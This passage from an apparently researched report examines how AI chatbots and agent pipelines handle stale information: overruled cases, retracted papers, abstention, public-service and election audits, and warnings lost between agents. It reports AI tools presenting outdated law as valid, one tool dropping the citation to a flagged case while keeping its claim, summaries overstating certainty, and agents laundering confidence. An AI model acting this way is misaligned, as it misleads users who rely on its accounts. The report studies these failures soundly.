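An accurate publication date doesn't show when the information on a page takes effect. The re-ranker compares only years, so it cannot distinguish a January page with the old rate from an April page of the same year with the new one. Comparing full dates would help in that case, but the newest page can still be wrong. If the ministry announces the 84-euro rate in March, its newest page gives the wrong figure for anyone who asks before 6 April. Avoiding that error requires the "effective from" field.

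### Overruled cases

Lawyers have tracked superseded sources since long before AI. Services called citators, the best known being Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, employ editors who read new decisions and flag the older cases that those decisions overrule, criticise or limit. The services are good, but *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies in which they missed or mislabelled a substantial share of the cases they should have flagged.

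An AI research tool built on one of these databases has access to the status of each case, but its answers may not reflect it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three such tools in spring 2024 on 202 legal questions, including some about overturned cases and recent changes in the law. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading information in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in a third. These figures cover all types of error, but several of the paper's examples involve outdated law.

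Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars, from a case called *Arturo D.*, as good law, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it. In another answer, the tool relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, but cited a different case that described *Casey*. That case was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol beside it. The symbol was correct for the cited case but misleading as support for the tool's statement, because a valid case can describe a rule that no longer applies.

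Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing anything. The researchers suspected that it wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the filter kept the claim but removed the citation, which was the lawyer's only clue that something was wrong. Keeping the citation and showing the flag would have been much better.

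These products have changed since the study. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover two later ones, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. The error rates are out of date, but the two ways of losing a flag could occur in any tool that attaches status to documents instead of to claims.

A model might also do the citator's work itself by reading new decisions and filling in the "superseded by" field. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 Supreme Court overrulings, giving each model the full text of the later opinion and asking which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 did better on overrulings since 1954 (82%) than on those before 1882 (35%).

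The researchers also named the earlier case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it. The correct answer was always "true". GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times and "unknown" 3 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and was wrong only 5 times. Gemini's behaviour is probably better for a citator, despite its much lower score (42% against 75%), because an editor can look into an "unknown", while a wrong "false" makes an overruled case appear to be still valid.

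Demir and Canbaz set a broader task, using 239 pairs of cases that experts had already labelled. They gave models the relevant passage and asked how the later court had treated the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79% right across five categories and caught 21 of the 30 cases (70%) that a later court had invalidated. This accuracy is useful for flagging decisions for an editor but not good enough to replace the editor. Both studies used models from 2025, so current models may well do better.

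Developers can also narrow what the tool searches. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search system for lawyers who represent people unable to pay. Its developers considered searching all state and federal case law but judged this too unreliable without information on which cases are still good law. Instead, they included earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. This approach relies on the office keeping its alerts up to date, which it has a reason to do.

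### Retracted papers

Scientific journals have a similar system. When they withdraw a paper because of errors or misconduct, they publish a retraction notice, and databases such as Retraction Watch collect these notices. A retracted paper differs slightly from a superseded rule because its findings may never have been sound, but it poses much the same problem for an AI system, since copies of the original stay in circulation without the notice.

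Models often fail to identify retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that had received a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted, often citing the lack of any sign of retraction in the text. When they did report a retraction, their explanation was usually wrong.

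False flags were rare, at 28 in nearly 49,000 answers about the titles and abstracts of sound papers. Even so, a model's flag is weak evidence that a paper has been retracted. If journals had retracted 1 paper in 1,000, a model with these error rates checking 100,000 papers would catch about 15 of the 100 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 57 others.

The models did far better when a paper was labelled as retracted. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had titles beginning "RETRACTED:", and when given the full text, the models recognised this in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the one for stated end dates. Models make good use of a status stated in the source but cannot be relied on to supply it when it is missing.

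Products with a search function are more likely to find the retraction label. In mid-2025, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. Two questions asked for an overview of the topic and its main publications, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

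The scoring was strict, because a system failed if one answer in five was wrong, and a description such as "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning. The overviews are a better guide to ordinary use, since few people ask whether a paper has been retracted. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. In an earlier experiment reported in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of such papers without mentioning retraction, and none of its 6,510 responses mentioned it.

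Other tests suggest that whether a tool flags a retracted paper depends largely on the data behind it. In a 2025 article excerpted by beSpacific, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to 5 of them, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without noting the retractions. One company representative told the magazine that the company's search engine had until recently lacked good retraction data, and some companies have since tried to fix the problem. The blogger aarontay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit, did flag a well-publicised retraction. The same post considers a user who uploads a PDF of a retracted paper. The file may predate the retraction notice, so the system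 would still have to look up the paper's status.

### When no current source is left

Filtering out old documents is safe only if the model reports when nothing suitable is left. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of several summaries states what that case decided. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

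Six language models chose a wrong summary in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an old model) of those cases. Most of the six were inexpensive, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger settings might produce fewer errors. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong summary 30% of the time, but it also rejected the right summary in 26% of the cases that included one. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved its wrong citations. A lawyer would check the answers on which the two disagreed, which seems worthwhile when the alternative is a wrong citation in a court filing.

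Search can make models less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions had no proper answer, for the same kinds of reasons as in AbstentionBench. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" lacks context because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

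| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search raised accuracy by 13 points and lowered abstention by an average of 7. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. Abstention in the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. Search is clearly worth having for these eight, though it does not make them better at recognising questions they cannot answer.

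The number of searches also matters. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times for a question, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. A model that keeps searching will usually find a related page, which can look like an answer. For the carer in the North, that would be a page with the national rate.

Xie and colleagues found that models abstained much more often when the search results included what they call negative evidence, such as a page stating that the answer is unknown. A ministry could therefore add a line to its national page: "Some regions pay a supplement, which this page does not list." The chatbot would then have grounds to mention the gap, even if it never found the regional page.

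## How is disclosure tested in deployed systems, and what do the tests find?

To find out whether a chatbot mentions gaps like this one, testers have to ask it questions and count both the needed warnings it omits and the unnecessary ones it gives. They need both counts because a chatbot could avoid omissions by warning about everything, or avoid unnecessary warnings by never warning.

Suppose an auditor asks the carer's chatbot 200 questions about benefits. For 40 of them, the right answer has changed since the model's training data ended. The auditor counts an answer as flagged if it warns that this particular information may be out of date.

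| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer has changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Right answer is the same | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

The chatbot catches 30 of the 40 changes (75%) and raises false alarms on 32 of the other 160 questions (20%). Although fewer than half of its flags are right, they are still useful, because the facts have changed for 48% of flagged answers (30 of 62), compared with 7% of unflagged ones.

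A standing notice in effect flags all 200 answers. It catches every changed fact but raises a false alarm on every unchanged one, so its warnings are right 20% of the time, the share of facts in the test that had changed.

The 48% also depends on the share of test questions that concern changed facts. Auditors have good reason to include many of these, because otherwise they would need thousands of questions to learn much. In ordinary use, perhaps 2% of questions concern something that has changed. Out of 1,000 ordinary questions, the same chatbot would flag 15 correctly and 196 needlessly, so only 7% of its flags would be right. The 75% and 20% rates should carry over better if the questions are similar to those in the test, which makes them more useful to a buyer comparing suppliers.

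Forty changed facts is also a small sample, so a result of 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the chatbot falls short of a 90% target, but not that it meets a 70% one.

Some false alarms matter less than others. The warning "This rate usually changes in April" is sensible even if a benefit rate happened to stay the same this year, but a similar warning about the capital of France is a nuisance. An auditor could report false alarms about facts that often change separately from those about facts that rarely do.

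### Whether the wrong answers carry the warnings

A chatbot that catches 75% of the changes may put a warning on more or less than 75% of its outdated answers. Suppose it searches the web and gives the current answer to 24 of the 40 changed questions and the old answer to the other 16. Its 30 flags could cover all 16 outdated answers, or they could cover all 24 current answers and only 6 of the outdated ones, leaving ten users with an old figure and no warning. The catch rate is 75% either way, so the auditor has to record for each answer both whether it was right and whether it had a flag.

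The auditor must also decide in advance which wording counts as a flag. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, tested several AI tools and noted that most of them include a general statement that they will make mistakes. Which? still found many errors, including a wrong figure for the ISA allowance, the yearly limit on saving in certain tax-free accounts. If the auditor counted a general statement as a flag, nearly every wrong answer from those tools would pass.

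Each published test of chatbots measures part of this disclosure. Laboratory benchmarks such as AbstentionBench score whether a model declines to answer, but they mostly test models on prepared questions rather than deployed products on users' own questions.

### Full Fact's daily questions

In August 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote that no independent public-interest mechanism systematically checked whether chatbots were accurate, transparent or timely, and it then built one. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that five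 chatbots were tested.

Full Fact marks answers against five criteria, and two of them expressly cover disclosure.

| Criterion | What the markers look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that reflect the evidence | Reliable answers to many of the questions |
| Transparency | Uncertainty, limitations and good sources stated | Uneven attribution of claims to sources |
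| Timeliness | Current information, and recognition that knowledge may be stale | Some outdated information given as current; some changes missed |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and across wordings | A handful of clear failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer |
| Civic responsibility | Balance, and no amplified misinformation | No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions |

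A disclosure rule should prevent the timeliness failures, because in these cases the chatbot presents an old fact as current. Full Fact points out that such errors have real consequences when the fact affects someone's rights or entitlements. According to its summary, they happen "sometimes", which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

On questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, without caveats. This is the same mistake as giving the carer in the North the national rate. A newer source would not correct it, because the rule is current where it applies. The chatbot needs to ask where the user lives or say which nation its answer covers.

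Asking the same questions every day is a strength of the report's method, because a chatbot can be wrong one day and right the next. A chatbot that gives the old benefit rate one day in five has an 80% chance of passing a test that asks once, but almost no chance of getting through ten weeks of daily questions without an error.

Repeating the questions doesn't make up for having so few, though. Full Fact's 22 questions, asked daily for 70 days, produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects. If three of those subjects had changed recently, the evidence on timeliness would come from only three facts.

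The timeliness criterion also gives a single mark for whether a figure is current and whether the answer warns that it could change, which an auditor of disclosure would want to assess separately. A chatbot that answers "84 euros" without a date gives a current figure but no warning, while one that answers "80 euros last June, but the rate usually rises in April" gives an old figure with a good warning. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to release the results in full, so outsiders should be able to mark the two separately.

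An answer key can be out of date even when it comes from an official page. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website wrongly gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation. A chatbot or a marker relying on that page would have got the wrong figure.

### CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, covered far more subjects by automating the question writing and the marking. They copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and had a language model write 22,066 questions with reference answers based on those pages. They modelled the questions' style on online forum posts to make them sound natural. Each question has an imagined asker with an age, an income, a level of education and a home in one of the UK's four nations.

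They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The main score, F1, combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The table gives each model's average score, first with a basic prompt and then with three sample answers in the prompt. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond those in the reference answer.

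| Model | F1, basic prompt | F1, with samples | Extra claims, basic | Extra claims, with samples | Abstention, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.840 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.797 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.860 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.803 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.80% |
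| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 0.20% |
| o3 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 0.20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.754 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.787 | 0.800 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.797 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.40% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.799 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 1.37% |

The models almost never abstained. The program that detected abstentions mislabelled 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions, so only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly above what these errors could produce. Kimi K2 also had the lowest score with the basic prompt. Majithia and colleagues suggest that it may have declined when it lacked an answer, which they consider good behaviour.

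Most answers matched the reference closely, but the average scores hide some that were almost entirely unsupported. In one example from the Open Data Institute, the British research organisation that led the study, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. In another, it gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. Both answers needed a caveat or a question more than extra facts. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, quality varied most on specialised or less common questions.

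A model gets no credit in the scoring for such a caveat. The abstention detector has a category for answers with a disclaimer, but Majithia and colleagues count these as ordinary answers because they consider disclaimers good practice and gov.uk uses them too. This is reasonable for measuring abstention, but it means the results don't show how many wrong answers came with a warning.

A warning could lower a model's score. If a reference answer contains six facts and a model states exactly those six, it scores an F1 of 1. If the model adds "this rate usually changes in April" and the reference answer doesn't mention it, the judge should count a seventh, unsupported claim. Precision then falls to 6/7 and F1 to 0.92, although the answer is better. Majithia and colleagues also adjusted the prompts that produced the reference answers so that the answers wouldn't refer people elsewhere unnecessarily.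 A model that sends the user to a local office may therefore lose points in the same way.

The judge seems to have been lenient about extra claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first even though its answers contained nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers, which averaged only about 500 characters. The judge must have found support for most of those claims, perhaps because many repeated each other. Majithia and colleagues found that the judge agreed well with human markers on a sample, but the scores look more useful for comparing models than for measuring their accuracy.

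The Open Data Institute also tested the models with the three sample answers added to the prompt. Six of the eleven models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower on accuracy. For three of the five, the drop was about 0.01 or less, too small to matter much to a user, but GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B each lost more than 0.04. The institute reported that "forcing models to be more concise" lowered their accuracy, although the researchers did not tell the models to be brief. A developer who wants short answers should therefore test whether they are still accurate and whether they still include warnings. This experiment did not measure the effect on warnings.

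CitizenQuery-UK also tests models rather than finished products. The models answered from memory through a programming interface, and Majithia and colleagues leave testing with search to future work. They warn that the reference answers will become outdated almost immediately, and plan regular updates that record what has changed. Those updates could be more useful for testing disclosure than the original dataset, because each would identify questions whose correct answers have changed.

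### Voting questions before the US midterms

The largest test of chatbots in actual use covered the US elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the second interim report for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. By then, the firm Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers from seven products, covering 63 close races. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are closer to what voters type than questions written by researchers.

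In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features) averaged about 7%.

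In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of its app. The nonprofit said it had gotten similar results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is serious in principle, because without the current information that its apps supply, Claude could look more out of date in such a test than it is for an ordinary voter. But if the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards explain little of the one-in-three rate. Publishing the rates for both interfaces, on the same questions and dates, would settle the dispute. The dispute also shows why GSA's contract clause is right to let the government test a system as its own users receive it.

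The summary does not report how many of the wrong answers included a warning. It counts refusals together with errors and missing answers. For four questions asked in both English and Spanish, these made up 32% of the Spanish results and 14% of the English ones. The figures are hard to interpret because they combine malfunctions with responsible abstentions, such as a refusal that sends a voter to the state election office.

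States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) comes closer to measuring disclosure. It checked answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries for errors and for whether they directed voters to their state's official election website. The 402 responses collected in early 2026, which covered three states, contained no factual errors. A few months earlier, the error rates were 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google.

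That perfect score is partly due to a change Google made during the study, when it began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no claims that could be wrong.

Accurate answers could also be incomplete. When voters asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. In Arizona, where candidates were still filing, every written answer to that question was incomplete. States United did not count these omissions as errors, because the candidates named were real. The study scored completeness and referrals, but not whether an answer warned voters that it might be incomplete, for example by saying "filing is still open, so there may be others."

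ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google did so in 55.6% of its written summaries. When asked where to find the nearest polling place, ChatGPT referred voters to a state site 88.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. States United attributes this difference to the fact that chatbots don't have the voter's address and must send them to the official lookup tool. ChatGPT therefore seems to refer voters elsewhere much more often when it obviously lacks the answer than when it has one that may be out of date.

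Error rates from such tests are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Tests of election answers in a single year produced error rates of 0%, 14% and 36%, but they used different questions, products and definitions of an error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This combined rate is even less useful for judging disclosure, since an answer can fail for reasons unrelated to warnings. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), another election study, also concentrates on accuracy, sourcing and gaps between languages.

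### From a test score to a disclosure duty

The four main tests were not audits of any legal duty, but a buyer or regulator could use parts of each.

| Test | Main strength | What it scores besides accuracy | What it leaves unclear about disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Daily repetition and marking by hand | Stated uncertainty, and recognition of stale knowledge | How often warnings are needless; results beyond 22 questions |
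| CitizenQuery-UK | Thousands of questions on public services | Abstention | Whether wrong answers carried a disclaimer; how products with search behave |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Real voters' wording and seven products | Refusals, combined with technical failures | Whether wrong answers carried a warning |
| States United | Separates accuracy from referral | Mentions of the official site | Whether the answer said what it lacked |

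Testing a system's answers can show that its manual is wrong. If a provider states that 95% of answers about benefits are right and an independent test on similar questions finds 80%, the agency has grounds to ask where the provider's figure came from. Such a test can't establish that the provider has complied with a documentation rule such as Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, because that requires reading the manual.

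Published results can also affect what a supplier must disclose. The Energy Department's contract clause covers only "known" limitations. Once Full Fact has reported that chatbots present one nation's rules as applying across the UK, a supplier of a similar product would find it harder to claim the problem was unknown. The same could apply to a US supplier whose chatbot gives people in one state another state's voting rules.

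Testing whether a chatbot meets GSA's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" would take questions on which reliable sources conflict or leave something out, alongside questions on which they agree. None of the four tests is built this way. Their error rates are weak evidence of whether a chatbot complies, because it may get wrong something its sources stated clearly, or pick the right figure from two conflicting pages without mentioning the conflict.

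OpenAI's Model Spec treats information that may have changed as a reason for uncertainty, and Full Fact's timeliness criterion matches this fairly closely. But a supplier could score well on that criterion by adding the same caution to every answer, unless graders also counted warnings about unchanged facts as errors.

One person could mark a test that counted both in under seven hours, at two minutes for each of the auditor's 200 answers. A second person could repeat the marking to check that they agreed on what counts as a warning. Finding 40 facts known to have changed, with the dates, would probably take longer. The planned updates to CitizenQuery-UK could supply many of them for the UK, and a benefits agency already has its own list because it set the new rates.

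## Why do warnings get lost between the model and the reader?

These tests count the warnings that reach the screen. When a warning is missing, a later stage may have removed it, or the system may never have detected the limit.

Suppose the benefits agency rebuilds the carer's chatbot as a chain of agents, which are language models that each do part of a task and pass on the result. On 8 April the search agent finds the ministry's new page but nothing about the North. Its warning could be lost piece by piece as the result passes along the chain.

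| Stage | Text that comes out | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent's notes | 84 euros nationally since 6 April. Regions may add a supplement; no page found for the North | Nothing |
| Hand-off to the writing agent | 84 euros nationally since 6 April. Regions may add a supplement | The failed search for the North |
| Answer in the agency's house style | The rate has been 84 euros since 6 April | The possible supplement |
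| Summary saved to the carer's file | Carer's benefit: 84 euros a week | The start date |
| Spoken reply a year later | You get 84 euros a week | Any sign that the figure is old |

Each edit looks reasonable to whoever makes it. Small losses also add up. If each of the four later stages independently kept a warning 90% of the time, only 66% of warnings would reach the reader.

### House style and word limits

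The agency, as the operator, writes the system prompt. It might ask for friendly, confident, one-sentence answers and tell the model not to send people elsewhere. Agencies have good reasons for such instructions, since callers dislike long answers, but the instructions leave little room for the supplement. A system prompt can also help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that theirs made models abstain more often.

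Style alone can change how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. A plain paraphrase changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for a version fit for The New York Times, the range was 44% to 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 48% to 75%, partly because it adopted verbs such as "discovered".

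Four of the five models changed the certainty of sentences from chest X-ray reports less often when simplifying them for a patient than when paraphrasing them. Asking for simple answers should therefore worry an agency less than asking for punchy ones.

The rates are approximate because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people, the judging model's assessments were closer to the group's average than a typical member's were.

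A word limit makes a model leave things out, and caveats are easy to drop. In CitizenQuery-UK, some models became slightly less accurate when they made fewer claims, but that experiment did not track warnings. Belem and colleagues found that the shorter length of rewrites did not fully explain the changes in certainty. An operator could exempt warnings from the limit, then compare answers with and without the limit to see whether the warnings still appear.

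### Summaries of scientific papers

Scientific papers state their limits carefully, so they are a good test of what summaries drop. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the originals, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping the group or quantity it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation.

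In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in that group, but omitted the weekly doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week duration.

The next table shows what share of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

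| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
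| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |

The study's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20% from the figures for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B.

Asking for accuracy made matters worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested, though the uncertainty is wide (from 1.1 to 3.3 times). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but add that nobody has tested this explanation. The effect may instead come from the scoring. A single broad claim counted against a summary, so a prompt that led to longer summaries would raise the rate of broad conclusions.

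The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion. Humans might have done worse in this comparison if a university press office had written their summaries.

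These rates overstate the harm. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening but will rarely mislead a doctor. Omitting a trial's doses and length is more serious.

There seems to be no direct replication with newer models. The nearest test, by Belem and colleagues, used mostly models from 2026 but measured certainty instead of scope. When five models rewrote or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed certainty, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the single sentences it rewrote as news.

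Results from the two studies conflict on one easy remedy, lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. In the later study, temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%. The studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right, but an operator cannot rely on temperature to preserve a warning.

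It is unclear why models strengthen claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated sweeping scientific statements higher than laypeople or experts did, which might explain why they write so many of them. But Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether models agree with a claim and whether they strengthen it.

The original papers may also contain fewer hedges than before. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with researchers using models to write but does not prove that they did, and other fields may differ.

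Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

### Hand-offs between agents

A summary has room for a caveat, but agents often pass each other something much narrower, such as a search query or a number in a form. If the search agent is unsure which of two readings of the carer's question is right, it still has to send one query, and that query doesn't show the uncertainty.

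*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when an uncertain decision is put into a tidy format and the next agent treats the tidiness as a sign of reliability. For example, a form that reads "Region: North. Rate: 84" looks like a verified Northern rate, although the region came from the carer's question and the rate from a national page.

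The next agent can look for problems itself, for instance by noticing that the page never mentions the North. This is harder than receiving the warning, because it has to reconstruct information the first agent already had.

Shi and colleagues compared later agents with and without a signal about the first agent's uncertainty. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. Their paper mainly argues for a way of designing agents, so it is better evidence that the signal helps than of how much it would improve a finished product.

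A confidence score, the obvious signal to send, does not show why the model is uncertain. A score of 70% might mean that two pages disagree, that the region is missing or that the arithmetic was difficult, and each problem calls for a different next step. *LProp* (2026) describes a trade-off between a bare score, which omits the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the decision, and a full description, which adds text that every later step must process.

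### Memory that nobody rechecks

Many assistants store facts about their users. Suppose an assistant has stored that a carer lives in the South and gets 84 euros. In June the carer mentions having registered with a doctor in the North. The carer hasn't said that the stored region is wrong, but it probably is, so the stored amount is probably wrong too.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 such conflicts across more than 100 everyday topics. It measures whether a model detects that the old belief no longer holds, rejects a question that assumes the old belief, and acts on the new situation without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the user's question. They also had trouble recognising that one change in a person's life should cast doubt on related memories, as the move to the North should cast doubt on the 84 euros.

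Even without a conflicting remark, the stored rate will probably be wrong by the next April. A memory that recorded when the assistant learned each fact, and from what source, would at least let software flag the rate for a new search, but "Gets 84 euros" includes neither a date nor a source.

### Voice and small screens

A written answer can indicate its limits with a date beside the figure, a link to the source or a note below. A voice assistant that reads out only the main text leaves all of these out, and a phone may hide them behind a button or below the visible part of the screen. The answer then passes a test of the generated text, even though the person hearing or reading it may not learn its limits.

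All the summarising experiments above compared written texts, so their rates do not apply to speech. A tester can measure this stage directly by recording what the assistant says aloud, or capturing the first screen, and marking the recording or screenshot instead of the generated text.

A warning is probably less likely to get lost if it is in the same sentence as the figure, as in "84 euros, not counting any Northern supplement", which takes about three seconds to say. A warning in a separate last sentence is easier to cut, and a caller who has heard the figure may hang up before hearing it.

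### When the user pushes back

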